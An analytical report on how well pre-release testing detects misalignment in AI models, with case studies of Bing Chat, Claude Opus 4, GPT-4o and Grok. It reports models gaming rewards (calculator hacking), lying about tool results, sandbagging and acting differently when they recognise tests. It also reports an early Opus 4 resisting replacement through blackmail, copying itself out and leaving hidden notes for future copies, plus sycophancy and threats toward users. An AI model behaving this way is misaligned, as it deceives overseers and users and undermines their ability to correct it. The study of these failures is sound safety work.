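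Karvonen and colleagues also question the more modest claim that these tools are good at suggesting ideas for auditors to test. They examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had helped researchers explain strange behaviour. In each case, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens some of the best examples of the tools' usefulness, though it doesn't prove that the tools were unnecessary, because an auditor may have many plausible guesses and need help choosing between them.

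A capable model could also pass a long behavioural audit by misbehaving so rarely that testers never see it, though it would still misbehave several times among millions of users. Anthropic tested this ability by asking Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time. The model never took the action in 4,000 attempts, when about 40 times would be expected. When Anthropic suggested a way to generate random choices, it took the action 18 times. Mythos Preview was poor at this strategy without help, but developers cannot assume that later models will be.

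The argument for using imperfect tests is that they can still prevent harm. Bowman identified three saboteurs in only two hours, and Anthropic corrected some of the training problems it found by monitoring models' internal activity. In *AuditBench*, ordinary chat revealed one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs, and adding a sparse autoencoder raised the number to eight. Two of the assisted prompting methods revealed the bias in 15 runs, so interpretability was not the only way to find it, but it would have helped an auditor who had not thought of the other methods.

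Using several imperfect methods should catch more faults than using one, as long as they fail in different cases. If one method misses 50% of faults, another misses 60%, and their failures are independent, together they would miss 30%. The *AuditBench* results suggest that assuming independence is too optimistic for a model that conceals its behaviour well, because nearly every tool failed on the hardest models.

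Extra time is therefore most valuable when auditors have a new method to apply or a specific lead to follow. When the two-hour game ended, Bowman had not resolved some warning signs about the benign models, including a false report one had written while acting as a monitor. In a real audit, Anthropic would have investigated these before release.

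## How well tests before release predict behaviour after it

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to find hidden faults and forecast how often the model will misbehave once millions of people use it. The accuracy of the forecast depends on how many samples of the model's behaviour the developer collects and how closely they resemble real use. More time before release improves the forecast only if it lets the developer collect more samples or make them more like real use.

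### The arithmetic of rare faults

If a fault appears in a small fraction p of conversations, the probability of missing it in n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). That probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which is 300,000 conversations for a fault that appears in one of every 100,000.

A fault that occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations would appear about 1,000 times a day in a model that handles 100 million conversations a day. If testers examine a million conversations and find no faults, the true rate could still be as high as three in a million, or 300 cases a day at that volume.

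If 1,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day with a new model, collecting 300,000 conversations takes 15 days. A developer with enough computing power can finish much sooner by having the model answer 300,000 stored prompts in parallel.

A large sample helps only if it includes whatever triggers the fault. Suppose a model invents references in one of every 100 conversations about veterinary medicine, and one in 1,000 of its users' conversations is on that subject. The fault then appears in one conversation in 100,000. Testers who ask only about veterinary medicine will probably find it within 300 conversations, while those who never ask about the subject won't find it however many conversations they run.

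### Forecasting from smaller samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each prompt. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply on the first attempt may get a harmful one on the thousandth. The researchers therefore estimated the probability that each prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour, and studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added prompts. Each time the number of prompts rose tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability moved towards zero by roughly the same proportion.

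For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour once in a million replies, and the worst of 1,000 prompts produces it once in 10,000. These probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so testing ten times as many prompts multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. If the next two tenfold increases do the same, the exponent for the worst of 100,000 prompts will be about −1.8, or roughly one reply in 60. A developer that can estimate such small probabilities could thus foresee a serious problem without having seen a single bad reply.

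When researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. They also tested misalignment by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions and multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had yet made the model prefer the misaligned answer.

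A tenfold difference is the gap between 100 cases a day and 1,000. A model's multiple-choice answers also may not match what it does with real tools. The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts are of the same kind, and although it reduces the number of samples a developer needs, it does not make them realistic.

### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI tackled realism with deployment simulation, in which a new model writes the next reply in a random sample of recent conversations with the current one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company turns these replies into a forecast and checks it:

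1. Use an automated auditor to search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
2. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind and count how often it appears. This rate is the forecast.
3. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses. Of the 20 categories it tracked, eleven were forbidden or harmful content, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

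The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered their main forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. After seeing the results, they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their method with. Both corrections made the method look worse, which is some reason to trust the final numbers.

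### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. The simulation predicted this correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had caused earlier models to fail, did so in seven (54%). These figures cover only disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, because the existing tests had no equivalent for misalignment. They also exclude cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5. With those included, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

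Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content. The tests had found no failures of that kind in any of the models, so they could not predict a change. Without that category, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the existing tests seven. The simulation still does better, but ten cases are too few to establish by how much. Across all 20 categories, including misalignment, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the larger changes 84% of the time.

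Predicting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were much bigger. The forecasts for five kinds of misalignment in GPT-5.4 show the range:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
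|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Claiming to have finished work | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, but they rose.

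Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with the assumption that rates would stay the same from one model to the next. The simulation's forecast was better in only 11 of the 20 categories, and on the measure they had registered it was no better on average. It was better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the simulation only where it works best.

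To find out where the errors came from, the researchers had GPT-5.4 reply again in its own past conversations and compared the new replies with the originals. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated software and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The main suspected cause was the software that generated the replies, which OpenAI has since changed.

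Forecasts help hold a company to account only if it checks them afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 system card that it had changed the simulation too much since the previous model to compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real use. It could still replay GPT-5.5's conversations, and the typical error for misaligned behaviour was again a factor of 1.5. This tested how realistic the simulation was, but it did not test a forecast made before release.

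OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more evidence than confirming a known one, because an auditor must recognise a pattern. Williams and colleagues searched 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds and found none. They assumed that they would reliably notice only those that appeared at least ten times, which let them rule out new kinds more common than about one in 35,000.

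Replaying one reply at a time can also understate the risk from agents. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of misbehaviour, an agent that takes 200 actions in a session will misbehave in about one session in 500. Early experiments with several replies in a row did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but they used chat conversations. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues made the simulated tools more realistic by giving the model that simulated them a copy of the original code, records of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without these additions.

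Outside testers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, but they can use public conversation logs. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent data. Using the WildChat forecasts, the researchers picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a modest result, but an outside group with two weeks and a large enough usage allowance could get it without private data.

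### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as a form of reward hacking. The GPT-5.4 system card lists it among deceptive behaviours as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations".

OpenAI was not tracking this behaviour when it released GPT-5.1. Another month of the same tests would probably not have revealed it, because none of them measured it. When Williams and colleagues later simulated the release, their automated auditor detected the behaviour. They conclude that the method would have caught it before any user encountered it.

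This result is encouraging, but one success in hindsight is little evidence of how often the auditor would miss rarer or subtler misalignment. Calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, which made it easier to find, and it was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the conversations it studied.

Although calculator hacking was already a known fault, the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was 21 times too low, the worst error in the study. A developer relying on that forecast would have expected the problem to nearly disappear, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to poor imitation of the real system. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation had improved by then, but after such a large error it would be sensible to confirm that result in real use.

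### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness can make even a large sample misleading. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They searched the model's chain of thought for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. They also looked for metagaming, reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model instead of about the task. A model that obeys a rule only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is in a test.

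| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Simulated use | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Model mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

When asked, the copy of GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every conventional test, often from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. This doesn't show that it was thinking about being tested during the task, when it mentioned this far less often. Most of the 26.8% comes from a single test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 tests for scheming, the model never mentioned an alignment test. The simulated conversations were close to real use on all three measures, which is probably the strongest argument for the method.

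Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that models covertly misbehaved more often when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less often when they added it. A model that recognises a test will therefore tend to look safer than it is.

Even without being trained to, a model can become more likely to mention that it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of o3 saved during training that aimed only to make the model more capable. The share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during this training, which included no such tests. A plausible reason is that working out how a task will be graded helps a model score well on many kinds of task.

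Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 55% of samples to 3%, and misaligned actions fell from 95% to under 1%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its reasoning about the grader. In another test, where a high score would stop the model's deployment, both metagaming and deliberate underperformance increased.

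According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it was in an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was less aware of being tested, which would make its good behaviour more trustworthy. But the model may have been just as aware and mentioned it less, which would make the awareness harder to detect and the results no more trustworthy than those for GPT-5.5.

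Other findings in the system card give some reason for caution about the optimistic reading. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in slightly more metagaming than GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. It was also somewhat better at following instructions about how to write its chain of thought, though it succeeded in only 1.3% of cases when the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long. These findings suggest that the model still thought about graders, but they don't show that it was hiding anything.

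A model can also recognise that it is being tested but misjudge what the test is for. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of samples. Its behaviour in those samples does not show how it acts with ordinary users or how it would try to pass the test it was actually taking. The UK AI Security Institute found lower rates of test awareness when it tested whether the model would sabotage safety research: 3.2% when the model started from scratch and 9% when it took over a task in which sabotage had already begun. The institute still treated its reassuring results with caution.

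Mentions of testing rose again with the next major model, GPT-6 Astra. Transformer, a news site, reported that Astra wrote about being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Apollo thought this limited what Apollo's tests could show. Astra also tends to reveal less in its reasoning, so it may recognise tests even more often than it mentions them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Results like this deserve more weight than a pass on a conventional test, provided the simulation is hard to recognise and the graders can still follow the model's reasoning.

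### What another week of testing can add

An extra week of testing adds information if the developer uses it to sample different kinds of conversations. The developer could make simulated tools behave more like the real ones, since poor imitation caused most of the largest errors in OpenAI's study. It could also write tests for a new feature that has no past conversations to replay, or offer the model to 0.1% of its users. If all its users together have 100 million conversations a day, a week of this would produce 700,000 real conversations, and a fault that appears once in 100,000 would turn up about seven times.

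Waiting for more past conversations is less useful, because the developer already has them. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week for a single model than between one model and the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They now think the most recent conversations probably give the best forecasts.

The week adds little if testers spend it repeating a test that the model recognises. If a model passes such a test 1,000 times, its failure rate on that test is probably below 0.3%, by the arithmetic above, and 9,000 more passes would lower that limit to 0.03%. But both figures describe how the model behaves when it detects a test, so the extra passes don't improve predictions of how it will behave with customers.

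Very rare faults are hard to find even with a realistic simulation. Testers would need about 30 million samples to find a fault that appears once in 10 million conversations, yet that fault would still occur ten times a day at the scale assumed here. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the bias. If testers could identify the riskiest 1% of conversations, and nearly all the failures fell within it, 300,000 samples would again be enough. This method would not work for a fault that depends on a new tool or ability, because past conversations might never trigger it.

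## Four releases examined: Bing Chat, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Grok

Explaining why a company released a particular faulty model requires knowing who wanted it out quickly, what testers looked for, what they found and what the company did about it. Accuracy figures for a large set of forecasts don't include this history. The records of four releases from 2023 to 2025 are detailed enough to attempt such an explanation. Bing Chat, an update to GPT-4o and an update to Grok are well-known failures. Testers of Claude Opus 4 found serious faults while there was still time to repair them.

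### Bing Chat

On February 7, 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. The commercial stakes were high. In its launch announcement, Microsoft estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches go unanswered, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called search the largest category of software.

Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft's AI Push*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation from June 2023, describes employees who thought Microsoft should learn from how people used ChatGPT before launching Bing Chat. OpenAI, which had built the model, also urged Microsoft to slow down because the model needed more training, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*, which draws on the same investigation. The Journal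 relied on anonymous sources.

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India since late 2020, using earlier models. Someone who apparently worked on the product claimed that Sydney ran in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this type, while the team focused on accuracy, security and responsible AI. The statement is quoted in the comments on the newsletter of Marcus, an AI expert and frequent critic of the industry.

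At least one user had complained before the launch. On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks earlier, Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot answered that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." The Microsoft representative who replied to Gupta seemed not to understand what was happening. Mollman (2023) notes that Fortune could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic, though they resemble what other users saw later. Microsoft has since taken the forum down, but Willison (2023) links to an archived copy.

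In April 2026, the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had created to check releases. According to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, Microsoft had earlier denied using GPT-4 in those tests and confirmed it after the article appeared. It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to that early version. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* lists the unapproved test among the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Sam Altman in 2023.

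After the launch, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him, and that he was unhappily married. Other users reported insults and threats.

Microsoft's first public assessment, *The new Bing & Edge*, published a little over a week after the launch, reported that 71% of ratings for the chatbot's answers were positive. Microsoft acknowledged that conversations of 15 or more questions could produce responses in a tone it had not intended. It suggested that this happened because long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and because the model tended to copy the user's tone.

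Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports a limit of five turns, and gHacks' *Microsoft knew that AI would go crazy months ago* also reports a daily cap of 50. Microsoft soon raised the conversation limit to six turns and planned further increases. The chatbot also began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings. These measures kept users away from the conditions that provoked the fault but did not change the model's tendencies.

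Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab", but this is hard to accept. One person can easily hold several conversations of 20 or 30 questions in a day, and Microsoft had reason to check how a new chatbot responds to provocation because Tay had turned racist soon after its release in 2016. Microsoft's field trial had also produced a warning, if Gupta's account is genuine. A longer trial would have achieved little if complaints never reached the people building the product.

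Microsoft could have read Gupta's complaint in minutes, but the extra training that OpenAI reportedly recommended would have taken weeks or months. The only correction Microsoft could have made without delaying the launch was to limit conversations to a short length.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 into an equally competitive market. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's new models beat OpenAI's latest on a software engineering test. There is no report that Anthropic moved the launch to beat a rival. Anthropic published a full system card on release.

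The assessment was Anthropic's first broad study of a model's alignment before release. Anthropic tested snapshots throughout fine-tuning. An automated auditor held 414 conversations with each version, based on 207 sets of instructions, and people spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts. Anthropic also asked employees to spend an hour or more each exploring near-final versions of Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4. The employees filed more than 100 formal reports but found no major new concern about alignment.

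Apollo Research examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In Apollo's scenarios, the model tried to write self-spreading worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Sometimes it continued the deception when questioned. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version externally or internally.

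Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests and traced most of it to excessive obedience. Early snapshots would follow almost any system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. In simulations where the prompt described a shopping assistant for illegal markets, the model would buy fentanyl or look for weapons-grade nuclear material. Most of Apollo's scenarios involved prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so an over-obedient model would do badly on them.

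Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Restoring the data was not enough by itself, and the fix took several changes to training. One test used a system prompt with instructions to sell sham medical products through an advice app. Early snapshots of the model complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

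Anthropic also found that one early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if it worked for Jones Foods, a fictional chicken company from an earlier experiment on deceptive AI. About 150,000 transcripts from that experiment had ended up in the pretraining data. Further training removed most of this behaviour.

Other faults remained in the final model. If a scenario indicated that it had already begun copying itself to outside servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this only "very late", so the tendency was still largely present at release. In another scenario, the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the replacement shared its values, and did so more often than its predecessors. The scenario left it no other way to avoid replacement, and Anthropic found that it preferred ethical means,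 such as pleading with decision-makers, when they were available.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 because it found no coherent hidden goals and judged the model about as likely to misbehave overall as earlier models. It also trusted its security to stop a model from copying itself outside the company's systems.

Testing led Anthropic to change this model before release, which is good evidence that early testing can work. But Anthropic's own tests had already revealed most of what Apollo found, so Anthropic would probably have made the repairs without Apollo. The evidence that the repairs worked comes mainly from Anthropic. Apollo did not repeat its tests on the final model, and Anthropic inferred from its own similar scenarios that the model would now do about as well as other models. A contributor to the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* praised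 the system card but called this "a strange choice". Repeating the tests would also have been worthwhile because a fault as severe as the early snapshot's obedience can hide subtler ones.

More time would therefore have allowed another round of Apollo's tests and earlier or longer training against the self-copying behaviour. The timing of the tests probably mattered more than their length. If Anthropic had first noticed the missing dataset in the final week before launch, it would have had to choose between postponing and releasing a model that helped plan terrorist attacks on request.

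### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI allowed only a week for catastrophic-risk tests before it launched GPT-4o. Almost a year later, on April 24 and 25, 2025, it replaced the model with a new version. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions, a pattern called sycophancy. Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode mentions a deadline or a competitor.

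OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to an overemphasis on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary, calls that explanation "paper thin". On May 2, OpenAI published a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them, so this signal can reward flattery. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases.

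An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training uses a weighted average of the two:

| Weight on user approval | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

If the weight starts at 0.1, the honest reply still scores higher after one change that adds 0.1. After two such changes, the flattering reply scores higher, and training then makes flattery more likely. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, so a fault of this kind would appear only in tests of the combined model.

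OpenAI tested the combined model, and nearly all the results looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Users also seemed to like the model in A/B tests, which give a small group the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm from malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination, but mainly to track overall progress.

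OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release, although employees had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems. The A/B tests could not replace such a test because they relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal. If training teaches a model to win users' approval, a high approval rating is weak evidence that the model is behaving well. Microsoft's 71% approval rating for Bing Chat had a similar weakness, since the average can be good even if the model behaves disturbingly in a small share of conversations.

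The best warning about the GPT-4o update came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model at length before launch in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought the update felt "slightly off", but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether this vague feeling justified holding back an update whose measurements were favourable. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

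Some of the effects were worse than embarrassing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI monitored the new version of GPT-4o over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours. Users had the worst version for about three days and some form of the update for about five.

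OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch even when the evidence is hard to quantify, and to offer some updates to volunteers first. The new tests did not cover every problem, and later in 2025 OpenAI missed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1.

An extra month of the same tests would probably have changed little, and a longer A/B test would have measured users' approval more precisely. Checking whether users stayed satisfied over time might have helped, and OpenAI admitted in its first account that it had not fully considered this. A suitable test was already available. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 four weeks later, it reported results from a sycophancy test that researchers had published in 2023 and from simulated conversations with manic and delusional users. These tests might not have caught the fault in GPT-4o, since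 the 2023 test mostly measures whether a model changes its answers and feedback to please the user. But running them would have taken computing power and some staff time, not a long delay.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI added an instruction for Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and making generalisations about people with Jewish surnames.

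xAI was about to launch its next model, Grok 4, on July 9. In *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, suggested that the offensive posts came from an early, unannounced release of that model. Ringer thought it was not ready and probably needed retraining, which xAI could not do by the launch. This would make Grok a clear case of hurry, but Ringer was speculating, and xAI gave a different explanation.

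Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed a change to the surrounding software, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, that accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* quotes some of them, which told Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending "people who are politically correct" and to understand the tone of a post. Grok then drew on posts by X users, including extremist ones. xAI stressed that the change was independent of the underlying language model. Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts".

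The faulty code was live for 16 hours before xAI stopped Grok's public replies. The company deleted posts, removed the old instructions, reorganised the software and published the new system prompt. Its first statement, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), credited X's millions of users with helping it find and correct problems quickly. xAI's explanation describes what broke but not any test of the change before it went live.

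It is debatable whether this was misalignment. xAI had told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about giving offence, so one could argue that Grok followed its instructions and that xAI made an ordinary engineering mistake in writing them. On that reading, the episode is weak evidence about Grok's own tendencies.

But nobody had instructed Grok to praise Hitler. A person told to be frank at work would not normally take this as permission for antisemitism, and a well-aligned model should not either. Early versions of Opus 4 had a similar weakness, obedience to harmful system prompts, which Anthropic treated as one of the model's most serious faults and trained against. Czopek also thinks Grok's training probably contributed. The most reasonable conclusion is that the deployed system (the model together with its instructions) was misaligned, but it is uncertain how much of the misalignment came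 from the model. Researchers could estimate this by giving several models the same instructions and posts and comparing the replies.

The correction may have been superficial. In April 2026, Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* still described Grok as prone to producing racist posts, nonconsensual sexual images of adults, and sexual images of children. The images mostly reflect misuse, because users request them, and the remark about racist posts may refer partly to July 2025. At the OpenAI trial, Musk testified that operating for profit creates some safety risk and agreed that this applies to xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. His testimony concerns incentives in general and does not show that xAI dropped any particular test.

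If xAI's explanation is right, a test lasting a few hours could have prevented the episode. The company could have replayed a few thousand recent X threads, including some with extremist posts, through the changed software and read the worst replies. The behaviour was common enough for users to notice within a day, so testers would not have needed the huge samples required to find rare faults.

Companies, and some laws, tie their main safety checks to new models, so smaller changes can easily go untested. A few lines of instructions can alter the behaviour of a system that has already passed its tests, and the person who edits them may not think of the edit as a release. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its own update, writing that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch."

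### Comparing the four

Here is how the cases fit the first section's four outcomes (untested, missed, known but released anyway, and repaired):

| Release | Outcome | Evidence of hurry | Time to first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Apparently no test of hostile behaviour in long conversations; one earlier complaint ignored | OpenAI reportedly advised delay | Less than two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4, obedience to harmful prompts | Found and mostly repaired | None reported | Before release |
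| Claude Opus 4, continuing to copy itself | Found late, released anyway | Late training against it | Only partial at release |
| GPT-4o update | No test for sycophancy; testers' unease overruled | None in OpenAI's accounts | Three days |
| Grok | No known test | New model due within two days | 16 hours |

Testers did not look specifically for the fault in any of the three failures, though the missing tests would have been fairly quick to run. This fits poorly with the simple version of the critics' argument, that a longer testing window would have solved the problem. The cases better support a different criticism, that the companies had no process for deciding what to do about a warning. Gupta's complaint led to no action, OpenAI let good numbers outweigh its testers' concerns, and nothing in xAI's account suggests that the changed instructions had to pass any check.

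Rushing could still be the underlying cause. A company that is always preparing the next launch may never spare staff to write a test for sycophancy or read a support forum, even if it gives enough time to each test it does run. Of the four releases, only Bing Chat has reported evidence that people proposed a delay and the company refused.

The fast corrections also took different forms. OpenAI and xAI could withdraw their updates within days because the fault was obvious to users and an older version was available. Microsoft had no earlier version of Bing Chat to restore, so it could only restrict how people used it. If a new model deceived people successfully, the fault would not be obvious and there would be no older version to restore.

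### Famous failures and quiet successes

These cases became famous because something went wrong or, with Claude Opus 4, because the developer published alarming results. That makes them a poor basis for estimating how often haste leads to misalignment. If companies rushed 50 of 100 releases and 10% of each group failed badly, a critic who collected the rushed failures would have five examples, even though rushing made no difference. To check this, the critic would also need the 45 rushed releases that went well and the five unrushed ones that failed, and journalists rarely write about either.

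Hindsight adds to the problem, because investigators who search for warnings after a failure usually find some. Microsoft's forums presumably contained many complaints in November 2022, and Gupta's stands out mainly because of what came later. Visible faults are also overrepresented. Insults, flattery and praise for Hitler make good screenshots, but a coding model's exaggerated test results do not, so the well-known cases are probably a poor guide to which kinds of misalignment are most common.

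Most of the details come from companies explaining their own mistakes. OpenAI's second account is unusually frank, but OpenAI chose what to include. xAI had an obvious interest in blaming a piece of code instead of the model it was about to replace.

Outsiders would learn more from better records of ordinary releases than from another well-known failure. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its release. If the company published what its expert testers thought of each update before launch, outsiders could see whether "slightly off" was a rare and useful warning or a comment testers make about most new versions.

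## Three OpenAI models of 2026: released, delayed and cancelled

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a known fault, delayed GPT-6 Astra for several weeks before releasing it, and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the same company made all three models and ran the first two through many of the same tests, they offer the closest available comparison between releasing a model promptly and waiting. The comparison is rough because much of OpenAI's safety work changed over the same summer.

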